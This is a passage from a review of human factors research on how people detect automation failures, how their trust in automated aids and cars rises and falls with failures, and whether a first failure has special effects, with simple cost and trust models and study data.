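*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this question for automation that becomes less reliable without warning. Sixty people used an automated aid to inspect pictures of smartphone screens for scratches. In a training phase, usually of 60 trials, they learned how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 percent. During the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed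 a "Failure" button if they judged that it had dropped.

After 100 trials, an aid that started at 90 percent reliability had to lose 4.59 points before the chance that a participant would report a decline reached one half. An aid that started at 75 percent had to lose only 2.52. This difference alone doesn't show that high reliability made people worse at noticing a decline, because the two groups may also have differed in how often they reported one when the aid had not declined. The figures below, calculated from the fitted model's coefficients, include the chance of such a false report for a typical participant after 100 trials.

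| Starting reliability | Chance of a report with no loss | After a loss of 5 points | After a loss of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People with the 75 percent aid reported a failure nearly a third of the time when there was none, so a general readiness to report failures explains a good deal of their lower threshold. A five-point loss raised the chance of a report by 37 percentage points for them and by 47 for people with the 90 percent aid, who were better at telling a decline from no decline.

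When an aid's reliability falls from 90 to 85 percent, the expected number of errors in 100 trials rises from 10 to 15. That rise is easier to distinguish from chance variation than the rise from 25 to 30 when reliability falls from 75 to 70 percent. So people with the more reliable aid had clearer evidence of small losses in reliability, yet they reported them less often. Tan and colleagues suggest that early experience of high reliability makes people more inclined to attribute the first few errors to chance. This is reasonable when the aid has a good record, but it delays the report when the aid really has changed.

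### Time on task and competing tasks

Rare failures also tend to come late in a session. An experimenter who allows one failure in half an hour will usually put it after a long stretch of normal operation, when the participant may be tired or bored. Psychologists have known for decades that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, even without automation.

Molloy and Parasuraman tested this by varying when the single failure occurred. More of the people doing all three flight tasks detected it when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than when it came in the last ten. The same was true of a group doing a simple visual watch-keeping task. The failure was equally rare whether it came early or late, so its rarity within the session cannot explain the difference. The difference could instead come from time on task or a growing expectation that nothing will happen.

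In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students missed conflicts only in the last half-hour, whether or not they had the aid. Students without it took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a conflict during the first hour and 30.4 seconds during the second. Nobody became slower at noticing an altitude reading that had turned into three Xs, so the long watch affected only the harder search, in which students had to compare the altitudes of several aircraft. A driver may likewise still notice a warning light after becoming slow to recognise that the car ahead is stationary.

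Bailey and Scerbo found a decline over several sessions, which is harder to attribute to fatigue because people can rest between sessions. The decline might reflect growing trust, boredom with the task or a habit of looking elsewhere. Three sessions are too few to show whether such a decline levels off.

Competing tasks seem to matter at least as much as time. In the second experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 paper, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. In Molloy and Parasuraman's study, participants who monitored only the engine gauges detected the single failure equally well early and late in the session. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey accordingly argue that people miss failures largely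 because something else is drawing their attention away from the automation.

However, people can miss failures even when monitoring is their only task. Sibley and colleagues' participants only had to supervise the search feeds, yet two-thirds overlooked the target that the automation missed. They had to divide their gaze among three feeds, so the amount to look at may matter more than the number of tasks. Participants who detected the failures had looked longer at the centre feed and returned to it more often.

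What else people can consult when the automation fails also matters. *Degree of automation* is how much of the work the automation takes over, from organising information to choosing an action. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), which used simulated air traffic control, concludes that a simpler aid alongside a more advanced one could help people when only the advanced one fails. If both fail, the simpler aid could make things worse, because a controller who checks one wrong answer against another may be more confident than one with no second aid to check.

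Drivers using partial automation usually choose their own competing task, such as reading a message. This makes the effects of time, competing tasks and the rarity of failures hard to separate. If the commuter's car has worked well for months, she has more reason to pick up her phone, and using it makes her more likely to miss the next failure. An experimenter who assigns the side task can measure how much it harms detection, but not whether reliable automation would have led people to take it up.

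### When checking less is the right choice

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that missed failures do not prove complacency. A person watching several things cannot look at all of them continuously, so even someone who divides her attention optimally will miss events that begin and end while she is looking elsewhere. To call her complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should check.

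The 1993 scores illustrate the point. A participant who looked at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognised a shifted pointer would catch a third of the ten-second malfunctions by looking every 30 seconds and 82 percent by looking every 12. The researchers had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. Those instructions give no basis for judging a 12-second interval right and a 30-second interval wrong.

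A simple model gives one possible standard. Suppose that each check costs *c*, failures arrive at random at rate *r*, and an undetected failure does harm that grows at *D* per unit of time. If the operator checks at intervals of length *T*, the checks cost *c*/*T* per unit of time. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 on average and does harm of *DT*/2. The total cost per unit of time is

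*c*/*T* + *rDT*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *T*, which is −*c*/*T*² + *rD*/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rD*)).

An operator might lose $5 worth of work each time she checks a pump controller that fails once every 100 hours on average. If each hour of undetected failure wastes $10 worth of product, she minimizes her total costs by checking every √(2 × 5/(0.01 × 10)) = 10 hours. If the controller failed 100 times less often, her best interval would be 100 hours, and a failure would go unnoticed for 50 hours on average instead of five. A researcher who measured only that delay might call her complacent, but her total costs would have fallen from $1 an hour to 10 cents.

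So a drop in checking can be a sensible response to better automation, though this may not explain the laboratory results. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and compares it with earlier data. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than the best strategy would have allowed. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper.

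In that model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the square-root formula. A deadline may explain the difference. In the 1993 task, the harm did not grow while a malfunction went unnoticed, because the participant either caught it within ten seconds or missed it. Call the time available *w* and the harm from a missed failure *M*. An operator who checks at intervals of *T*, where *T* is at least *w*, catches a share *w*/*T* of failures, and her cost per unit of time is

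*c*/*T* + *rM*(1 − *w*/*T*) = *rM* + (*c* − *rMw*)/*T*.

If the harm a check can be expected to prevent, *rMw*, is greater than what she loses by checking, she should now shorten the interval until it equals *w*, so that she catches every failure. If it is smaller, she should never check. As failures become rarer, the best interval therefore stays at *w* until checking is no longer worthwhile.

Driving is closer to this second case. A driver who looks up ten seconds after her car has failed to brake for a stopped vehicle has probably already crashed, rather than accumulated ten seconds' worth of harm. Suppose she has five seconds to react, a crash does $10 million of harm, and a glance in time always prevents it. If dangerous failures come once every 1,000 hours, each check is worth about $14, which far outweighs the effort of glancing at the road. If they come once every million hours, each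 check is worth about 1.4 cents. An hour of checking every five seconds is then worth $10, and some drivers might give that up to spend the hour on something else.

Even then, the calculation would not show what the commuter should do, because some of the harm falls on other people, as it did on the Honda's driver in San Antonio, and she has no right to risk their safety for her free time. Partial automation also requires her to supervise the car, however reliable it is.

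She doesn't know *r* for dangerous failures either. If her car has driven for 100 hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 33 hours, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one per million hours, she would need about three million failure-free hours, which only records from a large fleet of similar cars could supply.

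## How does trust change when failures come minutes apart?

Trust ratings usually rise slowly while automation works, drop when it fails, and recover over later encounters. In Lee and Moray's classic 1992 experiment, for example, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its two pumps and heater by hand or leave any of them to the automation. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed ten training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

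Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their data, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce for the US Air Force:

*R*ₜ = 0.57*R*ₜ₋₁ − 0.74*F*ₜ + 0.296*F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062*P*ₜ − 0.013*P*ₜ₋₁

*R* is the trust rating, *F* is the size of the fault on a scale from 1 to 4 (0 if there is none), and *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The subscript *t* marks the current trial, and *t*−1 marks the previous one.

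If a fault of the largest size occurs once and doesn't hurt the plant's performance, the trust rating drops by 0.74 × 4, or about three points. It is only half a point below its old level on the next trial, and 0.3 points below on the trial after that. This is a quick recovery, given that researchers often describe trust as easy to lose and hard to rebuild. In practice, a faulty pump would probably also spoil some of the output, which lowers trust further and for longer. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials. He also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so someone who has just seen a pump fail will likely check it more than usual.

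In the equation, only 57 percent of any change in trust carries over from one trial to the next, and about 1 percent is left after eight trials. Moray told Raeth and Reising that looking further back than one trial had not improved the fit. If the equation held for any length of use, a fault would lower trust by the same amount after 2,500 good trials as after the 25 that Lee and Moray's participants had.

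### Forty ratings in nine minutes

Yang and colleagues measured trust when failures came much closer together. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, spent four minutes writing about famous people, and then took a memory test of 40 trials. On each trial, they saw two pictures and picked the one they thought they had seen before. A decision aid then recommended one of the two, they gave a final answer, and the computer told them whether that answer was correct. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

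The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants in the laboratory took just under nine minutes on average to complete the 40 trials, so the 90 percent aid failed about every two and a quarter minutes and the 70 percent aid about every 45 seconds. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of trial.

| Participant's own answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
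|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Trust fell most when participants gave up a correct answer to follow bad advice, and significantly less when they kept the correct answer. So people partly forgave a failure that did no harm. If drivers react the same way, the commuter may lose little trust when she corrects a drift in time, even though the car made the same mistake as if she had hit the barrier.

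After the last trial, average trust was 57 with the 70 percent aid, 74 with the 80 percent aid and 82 with the 90 percent aid. The size of a single rise or fall in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that people trusted the less reliable aids less because the falls added up, not because they reacted more strongly to each failure.

A few failures can also leave trust lower than it was before any use. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* concerns external displays that show pedestrians what an automated vehicle is about to do. Average trust was 4.75 before use, rose to 5.32 after participants used a working display, and fell to 4.04 after they also saw it malfunction.

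### Failures in a row

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) used videos instead of a simulator. In each of three sessions, held two days apart, 42 students watched 30 clips of an automated car in a difficult situation. The car handled the first ten clips safely for half of the students and failed in all ten for the other half. The other 20 clips contained one, four or six failures, such as a crash into a broken-down truck in fog. After each of these 20 clips, the students rated six statements about the car on a seven-point scale.

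The ratings changed almost at once. Among students who had just watched ten failures, ratings averaged between 1.6 and 1.8, then rose to between 3.3 and 3.9 after one more clip. In the sessions with four or six failures, students who had watched ten successes lowered their ratings by about a point after the next clip.

Because the clips came in random order, some failures occurred in a row. Ayoub and colleagues analysed 236 single failures, 58 runs of two and 13 runs of three. Ratings were much lower for a single failure than for the successful clips just before and after it, and the same was true of the average rating for a run of two. The researchers did not compare runs of two with single failures, so it is unclear whether a second failure in a row lowers ratings further.

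The questions may also partly explain the quick recovery. One statement was that the car had reacted appropriately to its surroundings. A student who agreed with this after a safe clip may only have been describing what the car had just done, and might still have hesitated to buy one.

The students' decisions were slower to change than their ratings. Each clip paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. Whether the first ten clips had been successes or failures affected how often these decisions matched what the car was about to do, while the failure rate in the other 20 had no significant effect. The ratings had the opposite pattern. An experimenter who collected only ratings would conclude that the first ten clips no longer affected the students.

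Trust follows a similar curve in simulated drives. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Hergeth's team in which the first takeover request strongly reduced trust, but trust then rose from the first request to the eighth. Trust can also recover within the same drive after a harmless malfunction, such as one that ends with the car stopping safely at the roadside.

### An aid that improved while trust fell

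Trust doesn't always recover when automation gets better. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) summarises a 2024 study by Rittenberg and colleagues in which people used an automated aid for 300 trials. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other, and trust declined in both groups. According to an account by Dalhousie University, where the work took place, trust in the improving aid kept dropping even once the aid was always right.

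The same account suggests that people may have decided early on to ignore the aid, because it was right only half the time on a choice between two options, which is no better than a coin toss. The researchers did not tell participants how well the aid was doing, and someone who had stopped checking its advice would not have seen it improve. The very poor start probably mattered as well, since another group began with an aid that was already right 70 percent of the time, and their trust did rise as it got better.

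However, participants with the improving aid also performed better as it improved, so they probably had not ignored it altogether. Holland and colleagues therefore measured dependence directly. Their 80 participants first judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own. Trust did not change significantly in either group. But as the trials went on, people with the improving aid tended to switch to its answer more often, and people with the declining aid tended to switch less often. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself.

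Patton and Wickens found the reverse in their review, where ratings followed reliability more closely than dependence did. Feedback may account for some of the difference, since a person who never learns whether the aid was right has little reason to revise her opinion of it. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who puts an unreliable block before a reliable one can't treat the ratings from the reliable block as those of people who have only used reliable automation.

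### A model of two kinds of experience

A simple model helps to explain why ratings from a session full of failures may differ from ratings in ordinary use. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience, though it resembles a model that Yang and colleagues describe, in which trust follows a beta distribution (a standard way to represent an uncertain proportion). Let

trust = *a*/(*a* + *b*),

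where *a* and *b* both start at 1, so that trust starts at 0.5. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 5 to *b*.

If a share *f* of encounters are failures, then *a* grows by 1 − *f* per encounter on average and *b* by 5*f*. After many encounters, trust settles near

(1 − *f*)/(1 − *f* + 5*f*) = (1 − *f*)/(1 + 4*f*).

Trust ends up at about 0.59 when 12 percent of encounters fail and at about 0.995 when 0.1 percent fail. The weight of 5 is arbitrary, but the contrast doesn't depend on it. A weight of 3, which is closer to the ratio in Yang and colleagues' data, gives 0.71 and 0.997.

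Now suppose that an engineer halves the failure rate. Going from 12 to 6 percent raises trust from 0.59 to 0.76, or from 5.9 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 percent raises it from 9.95 to 9.975 on the same scale, a difference too small for anyone to mark. A researcher would conclude from the laboratory, where failures are frequent, that trust tracks reliability well, and from ordinary use, where they are rare, that it hardly responds, even if people formed their trust by the same rule in both.

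Short sessions also measure trust before it has settled. If every eighth encounter is a failure, modeled trust climbs to 0.89 before the first failure and then drops to 0.57. It peaks at 0.71 before the second failure and 0.67 before the third, while the low points barely change. Large swings in a half-hour session may therefore come from participants' inexperience, and they would shrink with use even if the automation stayed the same.

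The contrast with ordinary use applies mainly to dangerous failures. AAA's drivers intervened about 2.5 times an hour in hands-off cars in heavy traffic, and a commuter who counts each intervention as a failure may be on about the same part of the curve as a laboratory participant. Failures she doesn't notice would raise her trust, because she would count them as successes. If 12 percent of encounters fail and she notices a third of those failures, the modeled trust settles at 0.83 instead of 0.59. This fits Sibley and colleagues' finding that trust rose among participants who overlooked the failures.

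Another flaw in the model is that final trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not their order. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested the effect of order with 364 people, who saw an AI system classify 14 images, either as military security risks or as content harmful to children. For most participants, the system raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or one chosen at random. The model gives a final trust of 0.70 in all three cases, but Freel and colleagues found that both the timing and the severity of the mistake affected trust. They warn that designers could shape users' trust by making a sequence of results end well.

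The model has more trouble explaining Rittenberg and colleagues' results with an improving aid. It predicts that trust rises from 0.17 after the first 50 trials to 0.38 after all 300, but their participants' trust fell throughout. The missing feedback may explain part of the discrepancy, because people can only count successes they know about. Still, it is safer to use the model to estimate how trust ratings respond to different failure rates than to describe how people think.

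### What a clean session can teach

Some participants are in a control group that sees no failures, and others see only one, at the very end. A rational person would learn surprisingly little from such a session.

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per minute, the chance of seeing none in *T* minutes is e^(−*rT*). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. At that rate, *rT* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so after *T* minutes without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*T* per minute.

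The takeover experiments that de Winter and colleagues reviewed had a median length of 36 minutes. After 36 minutes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/36 per minute, or one failure every 12 minutes. A participant who saw no failures all session therefore still couldn't rule out that the car fails five times an hour, which would be intolerable for an owner. To rule out the 2023 disengagement rate of California's test vehicles, about one every 44 hours, she would need about 132 hours without a failure, or about six months of driving an hour each working day.

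When people nevertheless give high trust ratings after half an hour without a failure, most of their confidence must come from other sources, such as advertising, experience with other cars, or the belief that a university wouldn't put them in a dangerous simulator. Some of it may also come from watching the car handle situations they would have found difficult themselves, a source the formula ignores. A trust rating at that point may reflect what participants believed on arrival more than what they learned from the automation.

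### Rare events that most people never meet

Psychologists use the term *decisions from experience* for choices in which people learn the odds by trying the options instead of reading the odds. In such choices, people often act as if rare events were less likely than they are, whereas they often give rare events too much weight when they read the odds.

Part of the reason is sampling. Imagine 1,000 drivers who each make 200 trips in a car that fails dangerously once in every 1,000 trips. About 819 of them will see no dangerous failures, 164 will see one, and 17 will see more than one. If they all judged the risk purely by their own record, most would put it at zero, and those who had seen one failure would put it at one in 200, five times too high. Their estimates would average out to the correct rate, but each driver's estimate would be too low or too high.

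People may also give recent experience more weight than older experience, as Lee and Moray's equation implies for trust. If so, a driver who saw a failure last winter could eventually act much like a driver who has never seen one.

An experiment in which everybody meets several failures removes this sampling problem. Avetisyan and colleagues scheduled four errors for each student in the false-alarm and miss groups. That makes the data easier to analyse, but it also means that nobody in those groups could have underestimated errors for lack of having met one. The commuter with months of safe driving might underestimate them for that reason, and most owners of the same car would have records like hers.

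### One failure after thousands of successes

The counting model gives a definite prediction for someone who finally meets a failure after a long clean record.

| Successes before the first failure | Trust before | Trust after | Further successes needed to regain the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.944 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 | 5,005 |
| 5,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9988 | 25,005 |

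After seven successes, a failure removes more than a third of a person's trust. After 5,000 successes, it removes a tenth of one percent, because one event has little effect on such a long record. Full recovery takes far longer after 5,000 successes than after seven, but the loss is too small for anyone to notice.

An account based on violated expectations leads to a very different prediction. In this account, people react to the gap between what they expected and what happened, and they expect more of a car that has never failed them. In the counting model, a failure removes the fraction 5/(*a* + *b* + 5) of current trust, and this fraction shrinks as the record grows. If it instead stayed at 36 percent, its value after seven successes, a failure would lower the trust of a driver with 5,000 successes from 0.9998 to about 0.64. If surprise makes people react more strongly, her trust would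 fall further.

Under one account, her rating on a ten-point scale stays at almost exactly ten, while under the other it drops to 6.4 or lower. An experimenter wouldn't need many participants to detect this difference, but it would be difficult to give them thousands of successes first. The experiments above had at most a few hundred trials, so they don't test the prediction.

The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues suggested that people who have found an aid very reliable attribute its first few errors to chance, which would make the drop in trust small. But there is some evidence from driving simulators, though from small groups, that a malfunction lowers trust less when drivers have been told beforehand that it may happen and why, as one would expect if surprise causes the loss of trust. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much one failure lowered trust between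 aids that were right 70 and 90 percent of the time, but even the better aid failed on one trial in ten, so its users are unlikely to have been very surprised.

A large drop in trust on the road would not settle the question either, because the failure might be more severe than those in the laboratory. In the counting model, trust would fall from 0.9998 to 0.7 if one failure added about 2,140 to *b* instead of 5, and a driver whose car has run into a stationary vehicle may well give the failure that much weight. To separate surprise from severity, an experimenter would have to give the same mild failure to people who have had short and long runs without one.

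## Is the first failure different from the ones that follow?

The term *first-failure effect* covers two claims. One is that people respond worse to the first failure they meet than to later ones, for example by missing it or following wrong advice. The other is that the first failure lowers their trust more than later failures. The idea goes back to human factors researchers at the University of Illinois. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000) studied displays that point people towards targets, and Wickens and Xu (2002) reviewed work on trust and attention for the US Army in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*.

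Either claim could be true without the other. A driver may catch her car's first mistake at once and still be shocked that it happened, and a driver who never notices the mistake has no reason to trust the car less. The two effects could also be connected. Someone with high trust may check too little and respond badly to the first failure. Losing trust may then make her check more and respond better the next time.

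The easiest test is to compare how the same person responds to the automation's first and second failures, but by the second she has had some practice and may be more tired. A better-controlled test compares two groups at the same point in a session, when one group experiences its first failure and the other its second.

### A first or a second wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran the cleaner test, in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other values within range by itself. When something broke, a red light came on and an automated aid named the cause. Before confirming the diagnosis, the student could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. If the student confirmed the diagnosis,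 the aid carried out the repair. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The students spent about four hours on the first day learning to diagnose seven faults without the aid, and had to pass a 45-minute test on the second. On the third day, the experimenters introduced the aid, told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. They also told them that the session would have five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when it would really end.

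Every student's session ended with a wrong diagnosis, after five or 20 correct ones in a row. Half of the students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students without an earlier failure, 20.4 percent followed the wrong advice, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because the groups worked for about the same time. Lack of skill is also unlikely to explain it after so much training.

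But the difference is between nine students who followed the wrong advice in one half and two in the other. Reichenbach and colleagues report it as statistically significant, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.049. If one more student with an earlier failure had followed the wrong advice, the p-value would have been 0.12. An earlier failure probably helped, but the experiment shows only roughly how much.

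The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students without an earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong advice after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A longer run of correct diagnoses therefore did not make the first failure more harmful, at least when the run lasted two hours instead of half an hour. A commuter makes 20 trips in two working weeks, so the experiment can't show what happens after months.

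Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the results from the same 88 students again, along with a separate experiment. They point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in real use, and that it is hard to judge how compressing them into a couple of hours changed their strength.

### Trust recovered, but checking did not decline

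Reichenbach and colleagues analysed trust in the students who received 20 correct diagnoses. Those without an early failure trusted the aid more over the first three blocks, then lowered their ratings sharply after the final wrong diagnosis, to slightly below their starting level. Those with an early failure lost trust at once and regained it slowly, but never reached the other group's level. Their ratings fell again after the second failure, but less than after the first.

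The counting model from the previous section predicts a smaller drop in trust at the second failure than at the first, without treating the first failure as special. On a ten-point scale, modeled trust falls by 1.8 points when the first failure follows 20 successes, but by only 1.2 points if another failure came before those successes. The second drop is smaller because the person has more experience by then, including one failure. A smaller second drop is therefore not enough to show that a first failure has an extra effect on trust. A researcher would need to find a larger difference between the two drops than such a model predicts.

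Students who had seen an early failure also checked more, opening 97.4 percent of the information needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. This difference lasted through all four blocks, even while trust was recovering. If drivers behave similarly, the commuter might rate her trust at nine out of ten again a few weeks after a failure and still watch the road more closely than she did before it.

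Some students opened the information they needed and still followed the aid's wrong advice. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other five had opened everything they needed, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed its advice anyway, and gave no clear reason.

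### When a costly failure isn't a first-failure effect

In the other experiment Manzey and colleagues report, 56 students worked with the same simulation. Three groups of 14 used different versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of these 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with the share ranging from 36 to 50 percent across the groups. In a fourth group, which had no aid, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary information, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake.

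The aid clearly did harm when it failed, but it failed only once, so the students might have done just as badly at a second or third failure. An experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens and colleagues, 2015) has the same limit. After several trials with a perfect decision aid, one group lost the aid and another received wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. This shows that the kind of failure matters, but not whether a first failure does more harm than later ones.

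Manzey and colleagues report that in a study of simulated command and control decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without any aid, especially when the aid recommended one best choice. This is also an effect of automation failure in general. A researcher would have to compare the first failure with later ones before calling it a first-failure effect.

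Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic experiment shows how comparing the first failure with later ones can mislead. Students with an aid were much slower than students without one at the aid's first failure, but hardly slower at its second. The aided students had barely improved, and the gap closed mainly because the others became slower over the two hours.

Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) found no first-failure effect in their study of cockpit displays that predict where other aircraft will go. This may be because pilots who already treat a prediction as uncertain learn little from seeing it go wrong.

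### Training with deliberate failures

If one failure makes people more careful, trainers could cause one where it does no harm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this idea with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. The students used an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The experimenters told them all that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told these students afterwards which faults they had detected.

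The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Failure in the test | Students only told of possible failures | Students who met failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missing alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Second missing alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |

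The warning did little by itself, since 80 percent of the students who had received only a warning missed the first silent failure. After that failure, they did almost as well as the students who had experienced failures in training. Each group had only about ten people, so one student changes these percentages by about ten points, but the drop from 80 to 22 percent in the share who missed a failure is too large to come from one or two people.

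The training didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74 percent of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. It was the third automation failure of the test but the first wrong diagnosis any of them had received, so having seen two or more failures did not protect them from a new kind.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that had the opposite arrangement and a matching result. Students who received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. This pattern is not universal, since Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust could spread from one function of a system to another. Still, both training experiments suggest that trainers should demonstrate every kind of failure they want people to catch.

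*Experience of automation failures in training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016) left a week between training and test. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which again suggests that what they learned was specific to the kind of failure they had seen. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test session. Most experiments leave less than a week, but a driver might need to remember her training for years.

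### First and later takeovers in driving

In driving, most of the evidence comes from takeover requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In studies that measured both a first and a second takeover, people were about one second faster the second time. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in that second. Using a handheld device slowed people by about 1.3 seconds in the same analysis, so experience was one of the stronger influences.

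Part of the improvement may come from expecting another request. In a handful of studies, people took control about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals or bad weather was a sign that one was coming. The rest of the improvement may come from practice in moving the hands, finding the pedals and judging the traffic.

The average could also understate how badly some people respond the first time. Zhang and colleagues note that takeover times leave out participants who never react. If these participants are more common at the first request, leaving them out makes first responses look better than they were. A fast response can also be a poor one, since some drivers brake or steer dangerously hard when rushed.

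In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) tested whether preparation could remove the disadvantage of a first takeover. They divided 84 people equally into four groups. One group had no preparation, and the others spent about an hour learning about the car from a video or in virtual reality. The virtual reality groups also practised takeovers, using a game controller or a steering wheel and pedals.

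Everyone then drove a simulated car with conditional automation while watching a nature documentary. The drive had three blocks. Once in each block, the car asked the driver to take over within ten seconds because another car was blocking the lane.

| Preparation | Mean time to take over at the first urgent request | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 s | 2.23 s |
| Video | 3.72 s | 1.35 s |
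| Virtual reality, game controller | 2.94 s | 0.53 s |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 0.95 s |

At the second and third urgent requests, the groups no longer differed significantly. A single takeover on the simulated road had about the same effect as an hour of preparation. The people trained in virtual reality had already practised takeovers before their first one in the drive.

The video group was faster than the group without preparation, although its members had only read about takeovers and watched them. Two differences may explain why this preparation helped when the warning in Bahner and colleagues' study did little. A 30-minute video about particular situations gives more help than a general statement that the automation may fail. The drivers also heard a spoken request to take over, while Bahner's students had to discover a silent failure.

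The spread of the times may matter more for safety than the averages. The standard deviation in the group without preparation was about four times that in the game controller group, so some people must have been much slower than 4.63 seconds. Preparation seems to have helped the slowest drivers most. The group that trained with a wheel and pedals also kept the car steadier in its lane at first, but this advantage disappeared after the second urgent takeover.

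Trust rose with experience in the groups without practice. Among people with no preparation, the average rating rose from 3.73 after the first block to 5.18 after the third, while ratings in the virtual reality groups hardly changed. The first takeover may have lowered trust and later ones let it recover, or people without preparation may have started with low trust. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because people gave them only at the end of each block. Ebnali and colleagues acknowledge that participants came to expect failures, which are much rarer on real roads.

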